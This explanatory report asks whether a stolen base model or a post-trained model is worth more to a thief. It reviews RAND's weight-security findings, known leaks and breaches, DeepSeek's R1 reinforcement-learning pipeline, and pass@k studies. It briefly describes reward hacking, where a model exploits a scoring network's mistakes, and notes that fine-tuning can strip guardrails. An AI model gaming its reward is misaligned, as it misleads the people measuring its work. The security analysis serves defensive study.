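# Pretrained Base Models and Post-Trained Models as Targets of Theft: Which Is Worth More?

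## The files a laboratory produces and what is known about their theft

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It consists of a fairly short piece of code and a very long list of numbers, the weights, which determine how the program turns its input into a prediction. Training adjusts the weights. Engineers save copies of them along the way, called checkpoints, partly to recover from crashes and partly to keep what each stage has produced. A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek therefore holds a series of models, from a raw checkpoint that can only continue a text to the finished model that customers use. Any of them could be worth stealing. Which one is worth most depends on what the later stages of training add, what they cost, how much of the method outsiders already have, and what the thief wants to do.

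### From pretraining to deployment

Pretraining comes first. The developer gathers a very large body of text, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the network predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so as to reduce

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Nobody supplies the network with a list of facts or rules of grammar; it absorbs both because they help with prediction. The checkpoint at the end is the base model.

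Many laboratories then continue the same training on a smaller, better selected body of text, heavy in mathematics, code and long documents. This stage is called mid-training, or continued pretraining. The boundary between pretraining and mid-training is blurry in practice, and the checkpoints that developers publish as "base" models have often had some mid-training.

Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people or other models write example answers and the network trains to imitate them, usually with the same loss as before but computed only on the answer's tokens. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes several attempts at a problem without an example answer to imitate, a program or a second model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The problems, the tools for attempting them and the scorer together make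 up an RL environment. Safety training uses both techniques to make the model refuse certain requests. A developer may also keep a helpful-only model for internal testing, which is a checkpoint that follows instructions but has had no refusal training.

Deploying a model usually involves no further training. Engineers copy the finished weights, often in compressed form, onto the servers that handle customer requests, and add filters and monitoring. These protections are separate from the weights, so a stolen copy of the file does not include them.

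DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is an unusually clear public example because it released several checkpoints from one family and described the steps between them. V3-Base, from December 2024, has 671 billion weights. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, then briefly trained it further to handle longer texts. The company made R1-Zero from V3-Base by RL alone, without any example answers. During that training, accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

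For R1, released in January 2025, the engineers started again from V3-Base instead of continuing to train R1-Zero. They fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable worked solutions and ran RL on reasoning problems. They used the resulting checkpoint to generate a large number of solutions, kept about 600,000 of them, and added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual question-answering and other tasks. They then fine-tuned the original V3-Base on this combined set and finished with a round of RL that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

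Post-training changed the values of the weights but not their number, so V3-Base and R1 are files of practically the same size, about 670 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Stealing either over a network would take about as long. A laboratory keeps its base model after it has a finished one because it can start from the base again, as DeepSeek's engineers did several times.

The two files behave differently in use. Given the line "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:15. How long was the journey?", V3-Base continues with text that could plausibly follow it on a page, which might be the answer but might equally be four multiple-choice options or the next exercise on the worksheet. A user can make a solution the most likely continuation by placing a few solved problems before the new one. R1 needs no such examples to solve the problem. It writes out its working between markers, converting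 the times and perhaps checking the subtraction a second way, and then gives the answer, 3 hours 35 minutes. The difference is mostly one of convenience for a sum this easy, but on a hard problem the long working can determine whether the answer is right.

### Two views of the prize

One position is that a thief should want the base model. A model learns most of what it knows about subjects such as chemistry, law and programming languages in pretraining, which for years also used nearly all of the compute. Post-training is short by comparison, and much of the method is public. DeepSeek described how it trained R1 from V3-Base, and other groups have since reproduced parts of the procedure. On this view, a competent team that stole the base could redo the post-training to suit its own purposes with some weeks of work, and it would have no refusals to remove and fewer of the developer's choices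 already trained in.

The opposite position is that the finished model already contains what the base learned and is ready to use. It can answer questions, write code and operate tools as soon as somebody loads it onto suitable machines, whereas a base model still needs data, RL environments and people experienced in post-training. Post-training now takes a large share of the compute at some laboratories, and the published recipes may describe an older, smaller version of what the leading laboratories do. If so, a thief who takes the base gets work that several companies can already do, without the post-training that distinguishes the best models.

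### How weight theft became a concern

The public case for guarding weights took shape before this disagreement mattered much. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and identified about 38 distinct ways an attacker might get at a model's weights. They singled out the weights, ahead of training data or source code, because weights are expensive to produce and cheap to use. Training GPT-4 took OpenAI thousands of GPU-years and reportedly cost $78 million, while training Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. Producing weights also requires data and accumulated improvements in method. Using them requires only computing power, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens, and knowledge of the architecture (the layout of the network).

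In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nevo added that a thief escapes the developer's monitoring and can fine-tune away any guardrails trained into the model. Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model loses its worth once newer ones appear, and Nevo answered that it depends on the thief's purpose. In a contest between countries, the model's age matters, though a theft might still bring years of advantage. But Nevo said that someone who wants to do something terrible with the model won't care if a company has a better one a few months later.

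This reasoning fits a finished model somewhat better than a base model. The finished file is the product of all the spending, and someone can use it immediately for half a cent per thousand tokens. If fine-tuning removes guardrails as easily as Nevo said, a base model's lack of refusals is also less of an attraction than it first seems. But he was speaking in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Post-training added only modestly to the cost of a model then, and there was little reason to ask which checkpoint a thief had taken.

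The files differ in how exposed they are to theft as well as in how much they are worth. Nevo and colleagues pointed out that a commercial model has to be available online, which limits how far its owner can isolate it. They judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-facing model against the most capable attackers. A laboratory could in principle keep a base model on a closed network if no customer uses it. Staff are a risk to both. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of a chief executive who is 98% confident that any given one of 50 employees with full read access won't leak the weights. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of them does is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%.

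The methods used to develop a model can also be stolen, and they are harder to secure than its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by a second RAND team (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examined these techniques and design know-how, which are found in code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads. An owner can centralise weights because they sit in a few large files, whereas a researcher can disclose an idea in a chat at a conference. This bears on the case for the base model, because a thief who lacks the developer's post-training method might find it easier to acquire than the weights were. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also noted that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into them.

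### The record of theft

Nevo and colleagues counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA for public download, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. The leaked files were base models, and within weeks academics and hobbyists had fine-tuned them to follow instructions. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Its chief executive confirmed the leak and attributed it to an employee of a customer with early access. This model already followed instructions, and people used it as it was. Both developers had shared their files outside the company before the leaks, and neither leak involved a break-in.

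Little of comparable importance has come to light since. At the start of October 2026, Alper reported for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that Congressman Ro Khanna had written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. He asked the five companies to describe their defences and provide data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights illegally. He warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with one click, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity. Alper also noted that few cases of stolen weights are known. The many complaints by OpenAI and Anthropic about Chinese companies concern distillation, in which a developer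 trains its own model on another model's outputs without obtaining that model's weights.

NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports a claim by Jacob Coxon, who worked at both companies and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" China had spies at both, and that insiders could copy models out at any time. His warning carries some weight because he has experienced how the two companies vet their staff, but it is one former employee's estimate of who has access and isn't based on any identified theft.

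The newest case involves Fireworks AI, a supplier that runs open models for other companies. On 9 November 2026, it expanded its account of a break-in it had discovered on 6 October. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the company said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI Breach*, by the security engineer David (2026), describes the models as incomplete model weights and notes that Fireworks had at first found no evidence of access to customers' models. Neither account explains "incomplete", which could mean partial copies of a file or checkpoints from unfinished training. Since Fireworks deals in open models, the weights in a customer's account were probably an adapted version of a model that anyone can download, in which case only the customer's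 own post-training was secret.

The intruders at Fireworks do not seem to have been after model weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company blamed a financially motivated group and linked the breaches to a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to language models and resell it. Investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident-response arm, have seen such fraud run up more than $100,000 of charges in a day. These criminals sell the use of a finished model, which they can do without having the model file.

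The record is too small to show which checkpoint thieves prefer, and it probably omits the thefts that would matter most. A state that copied a frontier model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the victim might not notice. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which Nevo described to Rodriguez and Harris, the attackers had undetected access to their targets for about 14 months.

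### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Most of the usable evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download. Somebody who downloads DeepSeek's V3-Base can run it in private, train it further, or build a product on it, and can do almost anything else that a thief could do with a stolen base model. Because DeepSeek also published the post-trained model, researchers can compare what each is good for within one model family.

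Companies use such files in the same way commercially. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* summarises a congressional investigation into the practice. Airbnb has put models from Alibaba into its customer support, and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from China's Moonshot AI.

An open release is an imperfect stand-in for a theft because it normally comes with a technical report, code to run the model, a file that specifies the architecture, and the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens. A thief might get only the weights. Nevo and colleagues thought that an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, but in the interview Nevo said more cautiously that this is not always fully possible.

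Lawful users also get help. The developer corrects faults and answers questions, maintainers of serving software adapt it to the new model, and thousands of other users report problems. A thief has to do this work in secret with their own staff, which would hamper a criminal group far more than a state with its own laboratories. Both differences probably make a stolen base model look more useful than it would be, because training a model further takes more debugging and more knowledge of its internals than running it.

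The distance to the frontier is harder to correct for. An open-weight model gives no one an exclusive advantage, whereas a thief would presumably want a frontier checkpoint because it is better than anything available for free. A wider gap makes both the base and the post-trained model more valuable, but perhaps not equally. Public post-training recipes have been tested on publicly available base models. On a much stronger base, they might yield more because RL has more to draw out, or they might fall well short of the developer's own result because the public tasks are too easy to teach the model anything.

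## How reinforcement learning turns a base model into a reasoning model

How much a stolen base model is worth depends partly on how hard it is to turn it into a model that can reason at length. The simplest published method is to apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model, which is how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method, and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) later published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Nature* as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

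### One training step

A base model continues text, so the engineers first need a prompt whose natural continuation is a worked solution. DeepSeek's template takes a few sentences to describe a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant reasons before answering, with one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer. The prompt ends with the question and a label for the start of the assistant's reply, and whatever the model writes next is its attempt. DeepSeek's engineers left out any advice on how to reason because they wanted to see what the training would produce without hints.

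The model then writes a group of answers to the same question, 16 in R1-Zero's case. The answers differ because the software draws each token at random, using the probabilities the model assigns.

Next, a program scores every answer. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final result, which the model has to put in a fixed place such as a box, with the known solution. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. For a programming problem, it runs the code against a set of tests. A second reward of equal weight goes to answers that keep their reasoning inside the tags. The program doesn't check whether the reasoning is correct, so a solution that reaches the right number by mistake still gets full credit. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to score answers because its engineers had found that over a long RL run the model being trained drifts towards answers that exploit the scoring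 network's mistakes, a failure known as reward hacking.

The last part of the step is the update to the weights. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from one of its earlier papers, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The usual method before that, proximal policy optimization, needs an additional network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how good an answer is likely to turn out. GRPO replaces that estimate with the average score of the group, which saves a lot of memory and computing. It adjusts the weights to increase

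$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right],$$

where

$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_i \mid q)}, \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

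Here $q$ is the question, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, $o_i$ is the $i$-th answer and $r_i$ is its score. $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ writes that answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. $\theta_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the weights at the time of sampling, so $\rho_i$ measures how much more or less likely the answer has become since then. The advantage, $A_i$, is how many standard deviations the answer's score is above or below the group's average. The clip function keeps $\rho_i$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The final term is a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a reference copy of the model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. DeepSeek estimates the distance between the two models as $x - \log x - 1$, where $x = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_i \mid q)/\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$. This is zero when the models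 agree and positive otherwise. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over questions and sampled groups.

An example with four answers makes this easier to follow. Suppose the question is how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. The first answer adds the 33 multiples of 3 to the 19 multiples of 5, subtracts the 6 numbers it has counted twice, and gives 46, which is right. The second forgets the subtraction and gives 52. The third wrongly includes 100 and gives 47. The fourth counts only the numbers divisible by both and gives 6. If all four keep to the format, the format reward adds the same amount to each score and disappears when the algorithm subtracts the mean. That leaves scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of

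$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2}{4}} \approx 0.433.$$

The correct answer therefore gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each of the others gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. (DeepSeek's formula leaves open which version of the standard deviation to use. Dividing by 3 instead of 4 under the root gives $+1.5$ and $-0.5$, which changes the size of the step and nothing else.)

Immediately after sampling, the current and old weights are the same, so every $\rho_i$ is 1 and the clip has no effect. Leaving the penalty aside, the direction of the update is

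$$\nabla J = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big(1.73\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(o_1 \mid q) - 0.58\sum_{i=2}^{4}\nabla \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)\Big).$$

The algorithm makes the text of the first answer somewhat more likely and the text of the other three somewhat less likely. This is crude, because it discourages all of the second answer, which was fine until its last line. But such errors tend to cancel out over many questions. Steps that occur in right and wrong answers alike are made more likely in some cases and less likely in others, while steps that occur mostly in right answers, such as checking for double counting, become more likely overall.

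The clip matters once the weights have changed since the answers were sampled. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, updating the model after each, so the later batches came from a slightly out-of-date version of the model. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the algorithm stops reinforcing a good answer once it is 20% more likely than it was at sampling. In the first RL stage of R1, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which allows an elevenfold increase, because lower values cut off the learning signal for many tokens.

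The size of the advantage depends on how rare success is. If a fraction $p$ of the group is correct, each correct answer gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. With one success in 16 attempts, the success gets $+3.87$ and each failure gets $-0.26$. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses a variant of GRPO, discards such groups. So this kind of RL can only start from a base model that already solves some of the problems some of the time, and somebody has to choose problems of about the right difficulty for it.

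### What V3-Base became

DeepSeek repeated this step 10,400 times for R1-Zero, each time with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The engineers tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students with 30 problems a year and numerical answers. Guo and colleagues report that average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 problems to about 23. (The first version of DeepSeek's paper, from January 2025, gave 71.0%.) Accuracy reached 86.7% when they took the model's most common answer to each problem. On MATH, an older, easier set of contest problems, accuracy at the hardest of the five levels rose from about 55% to about 90%, while accuracy at the easy levels was high early on and then changed little.

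The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward included no term for length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. At step 8,200 the engineers doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped. The higher limit removed a penalty on long answers, since an answer cut off before its final line scores zero. Part of the late gain therefore came from a human decision to allow more computing on each attempt, so DeepSeek slightly overstates the model's role when it attributes the longer answers entirely to self-adaptation.

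R1-Zero was very good at the kinds of tasks its training had scored and poor at much else. Its reasoning mixed Chinese and English, the two main languages in V3-Base's training text, and its final answer was often only the bare result. On IF-Eval, which tests whether an answer follows explicit instructions about its form, R1-Zero scored 46.6%, lower than V3-Base's 58.6%. On Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several programming languages, it scored 12.2%, compared with 49.6% for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model that the company had made from the same base.

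### Why DeepSeek added supervised stages

These defects are the reason R1 has two rounds of supervised fine-tuning as well as two of RL. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores after each stage, in percent:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After first SFT | After first RL | After second SFT | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
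| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

Despite its additional training, R1 scores only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME and four points lower on the science questions. Its main gains are in following instructions, practical programming, and writing that a judge prefers. The first round of imitation training substantially reduced math performance, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples, and the RL that followed recovered most of the loss.

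DeepSeek says it added the first supervised stage mainly to improve product quality. It took most of the examples for this stage from R1-Zero. The engineers sampled R1-Zero's solutions to several thousand problems and kept those that were correct and reasonably legible. Annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. To stop the model from mixing languages, the engineers added a reward for the share of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this slightly lowered programming scores, but DeepSeek kept the reward anyway.

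No program can check whether a poem or a piece of advice is good, so for the final RL stage DeepSeek trained reward models to judge helpfulness and safety. It used them in only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. With longer use, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell, a problem that the rule-based scores had avoided.

The fourth column of the table shows V3-Base's scores after fine-tuning on the combined set of about 800,000 examples, before any RL of its own. Imitation alone brought the base to 78.1% on AIME, as high as R1-Zero got with 10,400 steps of RL. This matters for theft because, although someone had to run RL to produce a model that could write those examples, a person who has them and a strong base can train on them and skip the RL, at least for problems like these.

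### The same method on other bases

DeepSeek first tried RL on base models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, and neither made meaningful progress on AIME. Their answers just got longer and more repetitive. The method began to work at 32 billion weights, and DeepSeek concluded that its success depends heavily on the base model's capacity.

Other groups then tested it independently. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, started from Qwen2.5-32B, a public base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They collected 90,000 mathematics problems whose answers a program could check, and removed those that a small model either never solved or solved too easily. At each training step, they sampled 16 answers to each of 128 questions. They dropped the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Because the base model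 tended to ramble before this training, they limited answers to about 8,000 tokens at first and later raised the limit to 20,000. Training raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 2.08% for the base model to 37.08% for the resulting model, STILL-3-Zero-32B, or from less than one problem in 30 to about 11. Answers started at around 500 tokens and lengthened steadily during training. Accuracy was still rising when the researchers stopped.

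Chen and colleagues also tested whether the longer answers cause the improvement. They encouraged length in several ways, including rewarding it directly. The answers got longer, but accuracy fell because more of them hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion. They concluded that length is a by-product of better reasoning.

DeepSeek ran its own RL on the same Qwen base and reached 47.0%, ten points higher. It trained for more than 10,000 steps, on programming and science questions as well as mathematics, and allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. Two competent teams can therefore start with the same base model and published method and get quite different results. Both results were much further below the 77.9% that DeepSeek reached from V3-Base, which has about 20 times as many weights. The 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used on V3-Base were also effective on the smaller model. When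 DeepSeek skipped RL and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on those examples, the model scored 72.6%, far above either RL run on that base.

Probability explains part of the difference between bases. On problems as hard as AIME, a model that succeeds 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, whereas a model that succeeds 2.08% of the time has a 29% chance. Both figures assume that every problem is equally hard. Real problems vary, so the true shares are lower. Most of a weak base's attempts fall in groups where every answer is wrong, and these groups provide no training signal. Easier questions help, which is why Chen and colleagues filtered theirs.

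Size isn't the only factor, however. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), from researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, TikTok and BUPT, applied the method to ten base models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, two Mistral models, a mathematical model from DeepSeek, and versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with half a billion to 32 billion weights. The researchers saw self-checking emerge during training in small models outside the Qwen family, so DeepSeek's failure at 7 billion weights doesn't apply to all small models. They also found that base models behave quite differently from one another during training, so settings tuned on one may not suit another.

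Larger projects have mostly stopped using RL alone. For *INTELLECT-3* (2025), Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, another developer's public base model with 106 billion weights. It ran SFT first and then RL on up to 512 Nvidia H200 chips. Prime Intellect reports that the model leads its size class in mathematics, programming and science and beats many larger models. Because SFT came first, INTELLECT-3 is weak evidence about RL applied directly to a base model, but it is better evidence about what an outsider can do with someone else's base. Prime Intellect also published its training software, its full recipe and a large collection of RL environments.

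The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a September 2026 run that follows the same pattern. The developers did their own pretraining and mid-training on AMD chips. They ran RL only after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The RL had two stages. In the first, the model kept generating answers while its weights were being updated, which keeps the chips busy but means that some answers come from slightly old weights. In the second, each update waited for fresh answers, which Chen and colleagues had found gave better results. The software for both stages is open source.

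### How much reasoning was already in the base

There is good reason to doubt that right-or-wrong scores alone taught R1-Zero to reason. By 2024 the web was full of worked solutions, many of them written by other language models. A base model trained on such text would have learned to write out steps, check them and try again, even if it seldom did so unprompted. RL would then have needed only to make this behavior more frequent, and the phrase "directly on the base" would overstate RL's contribution.

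DeepSeek concedes much of this. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that V3-Base was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no machine-written text added on purpose, but that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models. The training data was also rich in mathematics and code. DeepSeek's researchers believe that this exposure enables the base model to produce plausible candidate solutions, among which RL can find and reinforce the good ones. Chen and colleagues found direct signs of reflection in Qwen2.5-32B before RL began. Their measure, based on counts of words associated with reflection, checking and correction in its answers to AIME problems, was already about 0.1. *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports the same behavior in the Qwen2.5 base models generally and warns that it may make them unrepresentative, which matters because most attempts to reproduce R1-Zero had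 used them.

To test whether the gains depended on reasoning-model output in the pretraining data, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so its training text could not have contained such output. After about 10,000 updates it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-following version. The same argument covers R1-Zero, because V3-Base, from which it was trained, has a cut-off of July 2024. The change in R1-Zero's use of the word "wait" during training also suggests that V3-Base did not begin with a strong habit of stopping to reconsider. DeepSeek-V3, which came from the same base through more conventional post-training, scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, about half of R1-Zero's result, so whatever V3-Base had absorbed, the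 kind of post-training mattered.

The control excludes only the long, self-correcting reasoning that models like o1 produce. It does not exclude ordinary worked solutions, and the base, which Alibaba specialised for mathematics, will have been trained on many of these. A cleaner test would be to pretrain a base on text without worked solutions and then run RL on it. That would be expensive, and none of these teams tried it. On the present evidence, DeepSeek's description is accurate about the procedure, since no imitation stage came between the base and the RL, but the base had already learned much of what the RL drew on. Whether RL can add an ability that the base lacks altogether is a separate question.

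The model may also have seen the test problems in training, since the 2024 AIME problems were online months before V3-Base's cut-off. DeepSeek removed passages that shared a run of ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question, about six million texts in mathematics alone, but admits that this would have missed paraphrases. R1 solved 75% of the problems on AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release, compared with 79.8% for 2024, so memorised answers probably explain little of the 2024 score.

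Where the reasoning came from makes no difference to a thief. A stolen base model is worth more if it already contains most of the reasoning, because the thief has less training left to do. Newer base models probably contain more of it than V3-Base did, since the web now holds a large amount of text from R1 and its successors, and laboratories can deliberately add reasoning during mid-training. A frontier base model stolen in 2026 might therefore need considerably less RL than V3-Base did, depending on the training data its laboratory chose.

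### What a thief with only a base would still need

Guo and colleagues say that bringing out a base model's potential requires hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough computing power. For the reasoning part of R1's training, DeepSeek collected about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug-fixing problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, and 15,000 logic puzzles. That is a small amount of data by the standards of pretraining, and much of it came from public contests and websites.

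Checking the model's answers takes more effort than you would guess from the numbers. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because no simple program can grade them. The contest sites don't publish their tests, so DeepSeek had to make its own for more than 7,000 problems, using one of its earlier models to write programs that generated test cases. The engineers discarded any case that a known correct solution failed, and of the rest kept those that caught known wrong solutions. A thief could do the same with any good open-weight model, but carelessly made tests would teach the stolen base model to exploit their gaps.

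The training takes a lot of computing for an individual but a modest amount for a company or a state. R1-Zero was trained for about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. A thief would also need software that lets many copies of the model write answers while other machines score them and update the weights. DeepSeek built a four-module system for this. Getting such software was a serious obstacle in early 2025, but Prime Intellect and the developers of the tools behind Instella-MoE have since published systems that do the same job. A thief would still have to adapt them to an unfamiliar architecture. By comparison, running the finished R1 requires no training, and DeepSeek's example instructions call for only 16 H800s.

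Experience with this kind of training is harder to get than the materials a thief can download. Chen and colleagues ran trials on a smaller model before training the 32-billion-parameter one. The number of attempts per question, the randomness of the sampling and how recently the answers had been generated all affected how far the training got. They note that replicating R1 is not straightforward even when the path is clear, particularly on a limited budget. A thief's first run on an unfamiliar base model would probably go worse than the published runs.

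Even a successful run would produce something like R1-Zero, which solves contest problems but is awkward for almost anything else. To turn that into a model people would want to use, DeepSeek needed the 800,000 supervised examples, 66,000 comparisons for its helpfulness judge, 106,000 labelled answers for its safety judge, and annotators to check the style. A thief can leave out the safety part. For much of the rest, DeepSeek used V3, a post-trained model it already had, to write examples, tidy up reasoning and judge answers. A thief would have to find a substitute for V3 among public models.

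Reinforcement learning also works best on tasks where answers can be checked quickly. DeepSeek did little RL on real software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate, and R1 improved much less there than in mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, R1 fixed 49.2%, compared with 42.0% for the ordinary V3. A thief who wanted to turn a stolen base model into a capable programming agent would have to build the slow, elaborate training environments that DeepSeek had not yet built.

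## What post-training adds and how far the base model limits it

RL made DeepSeek's V3-Base about five times as accurate on contest mathematics without showing it any worked solutions. RL may have taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or to reliably solve problems it could already solve occasionally. If RL only adds reliability, a stolen base model can already do nearly everything the finished model can, and a thief with enough computing power can get the same results by asking it many times. If RL adds ability, the thief has to add it again and may fail.

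### Success in one attempt and in many

Researchers try to separate the two explanations by comparing pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. Its pass@1 on that problem is 5%, and its pass@64 is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{64}\approx 0.96.$$

Drawing exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate, because a single lucky answer turns a failure into a success. Evaluators therefore draw a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and work out the chance that k answers picked at random from the n would include a correct one:

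$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With 2 correct answers out of 10, for example, pass@5 is $1-56/252$, or about 78%. The score on a whole test is the average over its problems.

That average can hide large differences. A model that solves every problem 5% of the time has the same pass@1 as a model that always solves one problem in 20 and never solves the others. With 64 attempts, the first model reaches 96% and the second stays at 5%. If RL then makes the first model solve 60% of the problems nine times out of ten and the rest never, its pass@1 rises from 5% to 54%, while its pass@64 falls from 96% to 60%. Most users would welcome the change, although the model can now solve fewer problems.

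A high pass@64 helps a thief only if the correct answer is easy to identify. In software it often is, because the thief can run a program's tests or try out an exploit. The thief can then stop at the first success, which takes 20 attempts on average at a 5% success rate and two at 50%. In that case, the value of RL is a tenfold saving in computing. Without such a check, a thief who generates 64 answers to a question about a chemical procedure at a 5% success rate gets about three correct ones and doesn't know which they are. Taking the most common answer can help, as it did for R1-Zero, but only if the answers are short enough to compare and the wrong answers vary. Repeated attempts are also no use to someone who wants a model to operate a live computer system, where the first wrong action may give the intruder away.

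### Base models given hundreds of attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to test whether RL adds ability. For mathematics, the researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion weights to versions that other groups had trained by RL alone, mostly those from *SimpleRL-Zoo*. The six tests ranged from school word problems to AIME. The researchers sampled up to 128 answers per problem on most tests and 1,024 on the small contest sets. The prompts contained no solved examples, which if anything handicapped the base models. For programming and image problems, they started from models that already followed instructions, because RL straight from a base model was unstable for those tasks.

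The RL versions were ahead at k = 1, but as k grew, the base models caught up and then usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-weight base led its RL version by about nine points at k = 128. Two RL models known for high AIME scores began up to 30 points ahead of their bases on that contest and also lost their lead. The 7-billion-weight base solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, while its RL version solved 19, all among those 23. Similarly, in the part of the programming test that Yue and colleagues report problem by problem, the RL version solved only one problem that its starting model had missed.

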